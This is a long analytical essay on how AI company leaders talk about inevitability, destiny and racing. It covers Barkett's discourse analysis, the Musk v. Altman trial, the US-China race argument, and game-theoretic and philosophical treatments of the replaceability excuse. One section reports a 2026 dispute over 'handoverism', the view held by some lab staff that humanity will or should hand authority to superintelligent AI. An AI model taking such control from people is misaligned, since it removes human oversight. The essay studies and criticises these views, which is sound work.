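The most detailed comparison of such texts is Barkett's, which covers Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten thousand). He chose them because they belong to the same genre, appeared weeks apart and came from competing companies with different attitudes to risk. He used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines what a writer includes and leaves out, and how the claims relate to the institution the writer speaks for.

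He combined two bodies of theory. The first concerns sociotechnical imaginaries, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They mostly studied countries, such as the United States when it promoted civilian nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" program. An imaginary is more than a forecast because it includes a judgment about how people ought to live. Once a society has settled on one, people tend to forget that it rests on choices that could have been different.

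Barkett extends the idea to companies. He argues that an AI executive who writes to humanity about its future is doing much the same thing as a government setting out a national science policy, except that the executive doesn't have to answer to voters.

The sociology of expectations studies how narrower promises attract resources. When an executive forecasts superintelligence within a decade, investors may fund more data centers, graduates may apply for jobs, and officials may start to treat the company as an authority. These responses make the forecast more likely to come true, and the field studies such self-fulfilling prophecies while they are still under way.

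Barkett found four rhetorical operations that, in his view, both essays share:

- **Self-exemption.** The writer disowns prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei complained of AI leaders who talk as if they were each "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and went on to predict a doubled human lifespan and the defeat of most diseases.
- **Teleological naturalization.** The writer presents the decisions of particular companies and investors as the next step in a long historical process. Altman summed up decades of disputed research and enormous spending in the three words "deep learning worked".
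- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a risk and then explains why people will overcome it. Altman answered the worry about jobs by noting that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer describes a future that people could hardly reach without his company, while barely mentioning the company as a business. He may use "we" for humanity in one sentence and for the company in another.

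Barkett clearly shows a writer exempting himself from prophecy in only one of the two essays. As evidence that Altman does this, Barkett cites his statement that the new age will bring "extremely high-stakes challenges", but Altman admits risk there without disowning prophecy.

Barkett's claim that both men present AGI as inevitable is also too strong for the 2024 texts. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote of "when (or if)" powerful AI would arrive and assumed for the sake of the essay that it would come fairly soon. He did describe a likely direction for humanity, but it was toward democracy and the rule of law. He did not plainly call AI inevitable until 2026. Barkett also says that Anthropic appears twice in the essay, but Amodei names it at least four times, including in the acknowledgments. The essay contains very little about Anthropic as a business, however, so Barkett's broader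 observation stands.

Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the similarity between the essays probably reflects the position both companies occupy. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressure may have contributed. The essays may also be similar because the two leaders learned to think about AI in the same place. When Amodei spoke at the think tank CFR, his host introduced him as a former vice president of research at OpenAI who had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. Because the two leaders are former colleagues, their essays are not independent evidence of how a company's position affects what its leaders say.

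Barkett proposed extending the comparison to other companies, including Meta. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter partly matches. He placed superintelligence in a long history of progress and admitted "novel safety concerns" before returning at once to the benefits. But he was open about his company's role, and even predicted that glasses, which Meta sells, would become people's main computing devices. His 2026 letter better fits the pattern of leaving out the company's business. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 6,542 words in it and found "balance of power" 23 times and "advertising" not once, although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter.

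A wider set of texts supports part of Barkett's argument. In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) analyzed 44 texts about OpenAI, including magazine features, podcasts, company posts, congressional testimony, leaked emails and lawsuits. They concluded that OpenAI's leaders want the company to be both the creator of AGI and its gatekeeper. In their account, the leaders pursue this goal by invoking threats, such as a new Cold War with China or the dangers of superintelligence, and then offering OpenAI as the solution.

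The best example of AI developers describing their work as destiny is a post that OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023. They called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on", said that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and concluded, "So we have to get it right." Within a few lines, the post moves from claiming that superintelligence is inevitable to presenting it as a mission. The word "we" is the weak point in this argument, because even if nobody can stop superintelligence, it does not follow that OpenAI should be the one to build it.

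Nieborg and colleagues also argue that inevitability is "less a statement of fact and more fundamentally an object of desire", because nobody can know every possible course of events. This goes too far, since some election results are safe to predict despite the same uncertainty. Their evidence about how OpenAI's leaders use claims of inevitability is more persuasive, but it comes from a short conference paper. They studied only OpenAI and did not report how often each theme appeared.

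Neither study measures whether readers were persuaded, a limit that Barkett acknowledges.

### The November 2026 dispute over human control

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, had already found such views common.

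People began to call the idea "handoverism". Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the word covers both the belief that humanity will give AI control of its future and the belief that it should. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the term to a larger audience on 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

On 18 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, appeared at a *New York Times* event. Altman said they agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman thought the hard part was how to prevent a deliberate or accidental handover, given the pressure on OpenAI and what other companies might try, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього*. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote soon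 afterwards, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

On 25 November, Mills reported that, according to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that presented the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

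Amodei replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes handing over government to AI but often favors automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

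Mills's report is better evidence of what some staff think than of what Amodei thinks. Mills did not say how many employees share the view, and "a consensus among some employees" could describe a dozen people or most of the company. The statements she cites from Amodei are mostly about particular tasks. The boldest comes from his 2024 essay, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think is worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possibility among several and said all of them had "tons of possible problems". He also wrote there that he was not suggesting AI should replace judges.

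However, much work falls between Amodei's categories of governing and doing tasks. Mills quotes him as saying in November 2024 that AI systems might one day lead research projects and be "ordering humans" around. Running a laboratory is a task, but it also involves authority over people. Amodei recognized the most serious case himself, saying that people should keep meaningful supervision over AI that builds its own successors because its abilities could otherwise outrun human control.

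His complaint about his rivals also has some support. OpenAI had announced an automated research intern in September, so, like Anthropic, it was moving toward automating the task he was most worried about. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) concludes that Altman, Wang and Amodei all want humans to keep authority, but differ on whether people might surrender it or become unable to use it.

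Teslo's acquaintance is more relevant to racing than any of the executives. He did not welcome rule by AI and feared that everyone might die, but he kept building it because he thought the outcome was already settled. He is one anonymous person, but his reasoning shows how believing that AI is inevitable can remove the objection to building it that fear of its dangers would otherwise raise.

### Faith or fundraising

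Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres gave the best-known ideological explanation of this language in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and promise a utopia in which technology transforms or replaces humanity, and that the movements' followers founded and funded much of the effort to build AGI. On this view, talk of destiny is sincere and works like a religion, making present harms look small beside a promised future.

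The rival explanation is that this talk is ordinary fundraising and recruitment, and some of the timing fits. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler suggested that Altman may have published "The Intelligence Age" when he did partly to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI has been raising money or preparing to for much of its recent history, and an essay on almost any date would have looked suspicious. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter is better evidence because it came out hours before an earnings call, as Windows Central notes, and Meta holds only four of those a year.

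Grand warnings can also serve as marketing. A reviewer in Fortune (2026) called Amodei's January essay as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, because Anthropic's work to prevent catastrophe also makes its models more reliable, which business customers want. The reviewer added that this did not make Amodei insincere. Amodei himself mentions that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it opposed government policy by arguing for AI regulation and chip controls, so speaking out evidently did little to put off investors.

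Fundraising cannot be the whole explanation. People were working toward AGI in the 1990s, when admitting it made them look foolish and brought them little money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Nieborg and colleagues note that its talk of saving the world from a dystopian future dates from then. They also found that its leaders later used success in that mission to justify creating a commercial arm. People can sincerely believe in a mission and later find that belief useful.

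What developers say privately is a better test of whether they believe this language, but little evidence is available. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* reports that Zuckerberg used that phrase in an internal memo announcing Meta's superintelligence laboratory. This is weak evidence against the idea that he saves such language for investors, because he was writing to staff he wanted to inspire during a hiring campaign, and CNBC published the memo. Fortune (2025) asked whether even the best-paid researchers need an inspiring mission, and if they do, a memo like this one is also a recruitment tool.

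The ideological explanation also has a problem, because the movements that Gebru and Torres group together include some of the fiercest opponents of the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Rationalist movement, wants an international halt to advanced AI development. Gebru and Torres group the optimists with the pessimists because both ultimately hope for a future transformed by technology. They may be right about those hopes, but people who share them disagree sharply about how fast to develop AI. Membership in one of these movements is therefore a poor predictor of whether a developer will race.

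Which explanation fits better depends on the kind of statement. A new era of prosperity is easy to sell, and a company that says it alone will bring that era about safely gives investors and recruits a reason to choose it. Talk of handing authority to AI is much harder to explain as marketing. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by such talk because they fear it is feeding a public backlash. In the same week, Maryland governor Wes Moore invoked the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents". Employees who tell friends or colleagues that AI will end up in charge don't obviously help their company by saying so, so at least some of them probably mean it.

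## The argument that someone worse would build it otherwise

People who fear advanced AI but build it anyway often defend the choice by arguing that if they do not build it, someone worse will. This replaceability argument combines the inevitability claim, that refusing would not stop the technology, with the destiny claim, that the speaker's own group has the task of building it before someone less suitable does.

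### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it in our place would be worse.
3. Our joining adds little speed to the field.
4. We can turn a lead into safety.
5. We will stay careful under pressure.

The opening premise does not require a fixed date, only that somebody gets there eventually.

Some made-up numbers show what each premise contributes. Suppose that without us a careless company is sure to build superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of disaster. If we join, we have a one in four chance of getting there first, and our version would carry a 10% chance of disaster. Joining then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. That gain is easy to lose:

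- If nobody else would have built it, there was no risk until we came along.
- If the rival is as careful as we are, beating it gains nothing.
- If our entry makes everybody a year faster, and each lost year of preparation adds two percentage points, the overall risk is 19.5% and most of the gain has gone.
- If a rival is so close behind that we have no time to use our lead, our version is as dangerous as theirs.
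- If our entry costs a year and competition also wears away half of our advantage in care, the overall risk is 20.75%, and the world would have been safer without us.

The five premises are matters of degree, so strength in one can make up for some weakness in another. If the rival were certain to cause a disaster, losing a year might be justified. But the safety argument for joining fails if any one premise is entirely false. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold.

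### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of executives' correspondence, lists the message among the exhibits in the 2026 trial between the two men.

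Altman went from saying AI was inevitable to proposing a new project in a few sentences, using only the first two premises, and he did not explain why Google would be worse. Musk probably needed no explanation. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

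The date of Altman's email is some evidence that he meant what he wrote. He made the argument in private, more than six months before OpenAI announced itself, when he had no product to sell. But he was writing to Musk, who was very rich, and the email may also have been a pitch. By October he was asking Musk for money, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

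By 2017 the founders were using the argument against one another. They were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control and most of the equity. In September his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him of his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship" and said they shared it. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In its own account of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) gave the same reason for rejecting his terms.

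OpenAI made the argument a public principle in its 2018 Charter, where it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. That promise follows from the same reasoning, since there is no point in beating a rival who is not worse. But OpenAI itself decides which rivals qualify, and people who founded a company because they distrusted the leading laboratory may be slow to trust another one.

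Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had measured how AI systems improved with more data and computing power when a model cost as little as $1,000 to train, and had forecast that the trend would continue up to models costing billions. They believed a technology that important had to be built properly and did not feel that OpenAI's leaders were taking this seriously, though he declined to go into the reasons in detail. He described the four years since as a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things.

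The founders have meant different things by "worse". The fear about Google was that one company would hold too much power, the fear about Musk was that one man would, and Anthropic's complaint about OpenAI was that it wasn't careful enough. The difference matters because a careful builder lowers the risk of an accident whatever their politics, while good intentions help only if the builder can control what they build. Brockman made this point in an email to Musk in January 2018, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to tell people that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

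### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the jury rejected his claims after three weeks of testimony and only two hours of deliberation. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors found he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on the merits. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

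The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise. It has even less bearing on whether founding OpenAI made anyone safer, because the judge had told the lawyers that the safety of AI was not on trial.

The trial did produce sworn testimony about motives. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk traced OpenAI's existence to an old argument about digital life in which Larry Page called him a "specieist". Altman testified that Musk's insistence on complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children.

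Both men testified that they had acted to keep AGI away from someone unsuitable. Their testimony fits what they and their colleagues wrote at the time, which makes it harder to believe that the founders invented the argument later for the public. But each man was defending his own motives, which were at issue in the case.

Brockman's private notes also show a financial motive. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to a second Fortune article (2026) on the trial. Fear of a dictator and hope of a fortune were both reasons to turn Musk down, so the decision does not show which mattered more to him.

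Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. PC Gamer's article on his testimony quotes an account of someone at Google DeepMind who felt they were in a race "that they couldn't pull out of". The account is second-hand, but it suggests that people at DeepMind, the lab OpenAI's founders feared would win, also felt trapped by the competition.

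### China as the worse builder

The national version of the argument replaces Google with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of it in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collect the main passages, which together make this case:

- Whoever controls superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
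- If AI can speed up AI research, a lead of "mere months could be decisive".
- China is still a formidable competitor.
- Once it is clear that the United States will win, it can offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

The last step is Aschenbrenner's explanation of how a lead would produce safety. It assumes that China would believe the promise, even though, by his own account, China would be about to lose any means of enforcing it.

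AI companies have cited the threat from China when asking the US government for help. *Against racing to AGI* recounts OpenAI's argument that some regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, would damage America's chances against China. In early 2025, Anthropic asked the government to keep its controls on chip exports, test models for national security risks, and help protect against industrial spies. It also wanted about 50 gigawatts of extra power for the industry by 2027, which Amodei compared to everything added to the US grid in 2024. OpenAI was thus using competition with China to argue for fewer rules, while Anthropic was using it to argue for more government involvement. Most of these requests would also have helped the companies commercially. Government testing is the clearest exception, because it takes up a developer's time.

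Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* separates the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim needs more support, because an American victory would have to be much better for the world, not only for Americans. A reasonable case for this is that voters, courts and newspapers can sometimes stop a democratic government from misusing power, while the Chinese government faces much weaker checks. But these checks do little to prevent an accident with a system that nobody knows how to control. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect the winner to dominate the world also assume that the winner will be able to control superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that the winner could control it has much less reason to care which country builds it first.

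*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that the race with China to build superintelligence was largely a Western story. He did not dismiss the fear behind it. Amadori and colleagues quote him as calling it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

An exchange between OpenAI's founders in July 2017 shows how early the story took hold. Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and thought this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed completely, and proposed that OpenAI turn from a nonprofit into a for-profit company the next year and eventually into a government project. According to OpenAI, the Chinese plan was meant to support farming, manufacturing,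 homeland security and surveillance. That is good reason to worry about surveillance, but it is not a plan to reach AGI first. Musk's remark was also about theft, and if China will take whatever American laboratories develop, faster development gives it more to take.

The evidence has become more mixed since then. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has called AGI its primary objective, and Amodei said in early 2025 that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American ones. But the Chinese government may not share these companies' aims or match their achievements. The two governments' 2026 hotline for AI incidents suggests that Beijing sees some danger that it shares with Washington, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing wants to be first, since Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they opened a hotline in 1963.

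China might not win even if it raced hard and America slowed down a little. Amodei estimated in early 2025 that Chinese chips were about four years behind and that the gap would take ten or twenty years to close. If he was roughly right, the United States could lose some months and still stay ahead. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner would answer that a few months might be decisive once AI improves itself, and that DeepSeek managed well with relatively few chips. This is a fair answer, but it applies mainly to a close race, and the hardware gap is a reason to doubt that the race is close. The way America races could also make the race closer. Amodei, a strong supporter of export controls, admitted that they might even stimulate China's efforts.

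### Whether new laboratories add speed and stay careful

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI's founders started their laboratory the next year because they distrusted Google, and Amodei's group started Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023. That year, Sutskever and other OpenAI directors removed Altman as head of the company, but he returned five days later. Sutskever went on to found Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build only safe superintelligence. Each new company gave safety as a reason for its existence and also added a competitor. If the founders of several laboratories each believe theirs is the safest, at most one of them can be right.

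The growing number of laboratories does not by itself show that the field moved faster. Some of the founders' effort may only have moved researchers between employers. When OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Higher pay attracts more people to a field in the long run, but it is hard to say how many.

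In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could end up helping Google, the rival it was meant to restrain. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance at once and apply it on a far larger scale.

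The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the strongest evidence that a new laboratory can speed up the race. Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from general release. Anthropic had a first version of Claude but delayed its release by roughly six months. Amodei said the company was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI, which was founded to keep Google from developing advanced AI first, released ChatGPT, and Google and other competitors hurried to follow. Another company would probably have released something similar within a year or two, because the necessary research and chips were available. But in the example above, losing one year was enough to remove most of the benefit of joining.

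Anthropic's delay is also the best evidence that a company can stay careful under pressure. Amodei believes the delay had real commercial consequences, and the company accepted them even though no accident or regulator had forced it to wait. But Anthropic was then a young company with no product on the market and far less to lose than it has now. The delay also shows how little one company's caution achieves when another is ready to release.

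OpenAI's early history is less encouraging. In December 2016, a year after OpenAI's launch, Musk wondered in an email whether making it a nonprofit had been a mistake, because "Sense of urgency is not as high." In their letter of September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. In 2026, Altman told the court that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

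Altman may well be right about the money, since OpenAI's leaders had concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. But the replaceability argument can justify almost any such step. A laboratory that falls behind cannot build the technology first, so anything that keeps it ahead seems to serve safety, even adding investors who expect a return. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that the judge noticed something similar in Musk, who warned of AI's dangers while building a company "in the exact same space".

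A laboratory that stays ahead must still use its lead to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that being at the frontier lets researchers study directly how to align the most capable systems and use those systems as assistants in safety research. Both are good reasons to have access to a powerful model, but a company a few months behind the leader would have most of the same advantages.

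The other way to use a lead is to slow down while rivals are too far behind to overtake. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's view that a few months could be decisive. If he is right, a leader who spends two months on extra tests or negotiations risks losing everything. The belief that makes being ahead seem so important therefore also makes it seem reckless to give up any of the lead for safety.

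### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the company's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", aims to prove that a company can behave responsibly and to get competitors to do the same, rather than to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Rivals can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, match its practices to attract staff, and face better-informed public scrutiny because it shares its analyses of risk. He concludes that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it.

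This argument is better than the simple one because Anthropic doesn't have to finish first. If it makes its rivals safer, it has done some good even if one of them builds superintelligence. But the argument depends on those rivals being open to influence, which fits badly with the idea that they are too irresponsible to trust.

Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says he sometimes sees something similar with customers and the media.

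The mechanism is plausible, since companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is the only source, he names no company or practice, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as its models become more dangerous, is easier to check. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies published their own versions within a few months. That is real influence, though publishing a policy is much easier than delaying a product because of it.

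He also admits that the strategy has a drawback. He wrote that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. These remarks suggest that a close second place might be better than first, with most of the influence and less of the acceleration, but he does not estimate either effect. He believes Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" and says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But the record cannot show how fast or how safely the field would have moved without Anthropic. His comparison with OpenAI cannot show this either, because the two companies have been pushing each other to move faster the whole time.

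Anthropic has sometimes made a case to investors that sounds more like an ordinary race. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This may have been only salesmanship, but investors who put in money for that reason would expect Anthropic to try to be one of those companies.

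Amodei still relies partly on the replaceability argument. He now wants the industry to slow down, but he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Neither that promise nor the one in OpenAI's Charter covers the possibility that the company making it does more harm by speeding up the field than good by influencing it.

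### Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

Philosophers debated this kind of excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a chemist without such scruples, who would pursue the work more enthusiastically.

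A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, would apparently tell George to take the job. Williams objected to how easily utilitarians reach this answer. They treat George's deepest convictions as just one more item to weigh, and hold him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thought each person is specially responsible for their own actions, and that people lose their integrity if they must drop their commitments whenever somebody else's plans change which action would have the best effects.

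George has a stronger case for taking the job than a founder has for starting an AI company. The laboratory and the post already exist, so he adds no new competitor. He also makes the world safer by working with less enthusiasm than his replacement would, which a company that has to stay at the front cannot do. The comparison fits an engineer who takes an existing job at an AI laboratory and argues for caution there much better than it fits the laboratory's founders.

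Jonathan Glover challenged this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one bowl and leaves one person hungry. The next time, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a person must count their share of a harm even when that share is too small to notice.

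This answers the engineer who thinks that one more employee at a laboratory adds too little to matter, but not one who says that the next candidate would do exactly the same work, because then the total harm stays the same whoever takes the job. Some people would still refuse the job. Glover discussed the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover gave more weight to consequences, and he stressed that these include side effects, such as the example a person sets for others.

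Few people are perfectly replaceable once side effects count. A respected researcher who joins a laboratory helps it recruit others, and one who refuses and explains why makes recruiting harder. Amodei's evidence supports this. If he is right that a few candidates can change a company's practices by turning it down and giving their reasons, then a refusal makes a difference even when somebody else takes the job. The same would be true of candidates who turned down Anthropic.

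## How beliefs about rivals change behaviour in a race

Someone who says "if we don't build it, someone worse will" is predicting what other people will do. Unlike comets, people can hear predictions about themselves and respond to them.

### A rumor that ruins a bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, used an imaginary bank to show how a belief can come true because people act on it. In 1932 the bank is solvent and busy. Then some depositors hear a rumor that it is failing and queue to withdraw their money. Others see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation".

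The word "false" matters because if the bank had already been insolvent, the rumor would simply have been correct. Likewise, if AI companies would race whatever anybody said, people who call the race inevitable are only reporting a fact. But Merton warned that a prophet whose words had caused an event would cite it as proof that he had been right from the start.

Merton also applied the idea to war. When two nations believe war between them is inevitable, each builds up its arms and calls its own moves defensive and the other's offensive, until the expectation helps to produce the war. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because people change their behavior in response to it. A warning about a reckless AI race could work this way if it frightened companies or governments into an agreement.

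He thought self-fulfilling prophecies operate only where nobody has deliberately set up institutions to control them. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance was not the only cause of the fall, since the economy also recovered during those years and many weak banks had already closed. But it removed the reason to panic, because an insured depositor can leave her money in the bank whatever the other depositors do.

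### When talk can start a race

Without insurance, a depositor should leave her money alone if the others will do the same, and withdraw it if they won't. Game theorists call this kind of situation a coordination game. Two AI companies might be in one too. Suppose each can be cautious or race, and the payoffs to our company are:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We are cautious** | 4 | 0 |
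| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

We do better by doing what the rival does, whether that is being cautious (4 against 3) or racing (2 against 0). Mutual caution and mutual racing are therefore both stable, though mutual caution is twice as good for everyone.

Our best choice depends on the probability, p, that we assign to the rival being cautious. On average, caution is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Caution is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be more than two thirds.

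A company that is 80% sure its rival will be cautious will be cautious too, because it expects a payoff of 3.2 from caution and 2.8 from racing. Suppose its leaders then hear speeches saying that nobody can stop the race, and their confidence drops to 60%. The expected payoff is now 2.4 from caution and 2.6 from racing, so they race. If the rival's leaders hear the same speeches and make the same calculation, each company gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had been cautious, even though neither has become greedier or more reckless.

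If the payoff for racing against a cautious rival rises from 3 to 5, racing gives a higher payoff whether the rival is cautious (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual caution to mutual racing. Talk about what the rival will do doesn't change the company's choice in this case, because the company would race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back.

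Inevitability claims can therefore start a race only in some situations, by lowering p. Destiny claims can instead change the payoffs. If a leader comes to believe that building superintelligence alone would be better than reaching it safely alongside others, his payoff for building it alone rises from 3 to 5, and no reassurance about his rivals will then make him cautious.

Some economists describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". A country that pauses while its rival continues always loses by this measure. But the measure has no term for a disaster, which the paper treats as a more distant concern than defeat, so a country that used it could never gain by being careful. A government that cared only about relative capability would race,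 but the formula is not evidence that any such government exists.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race gives the companies more choices than "race" or "be cautious". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

- **Capability.** Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
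- **Safety.** Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **Winning.** A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **Disaster.** The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
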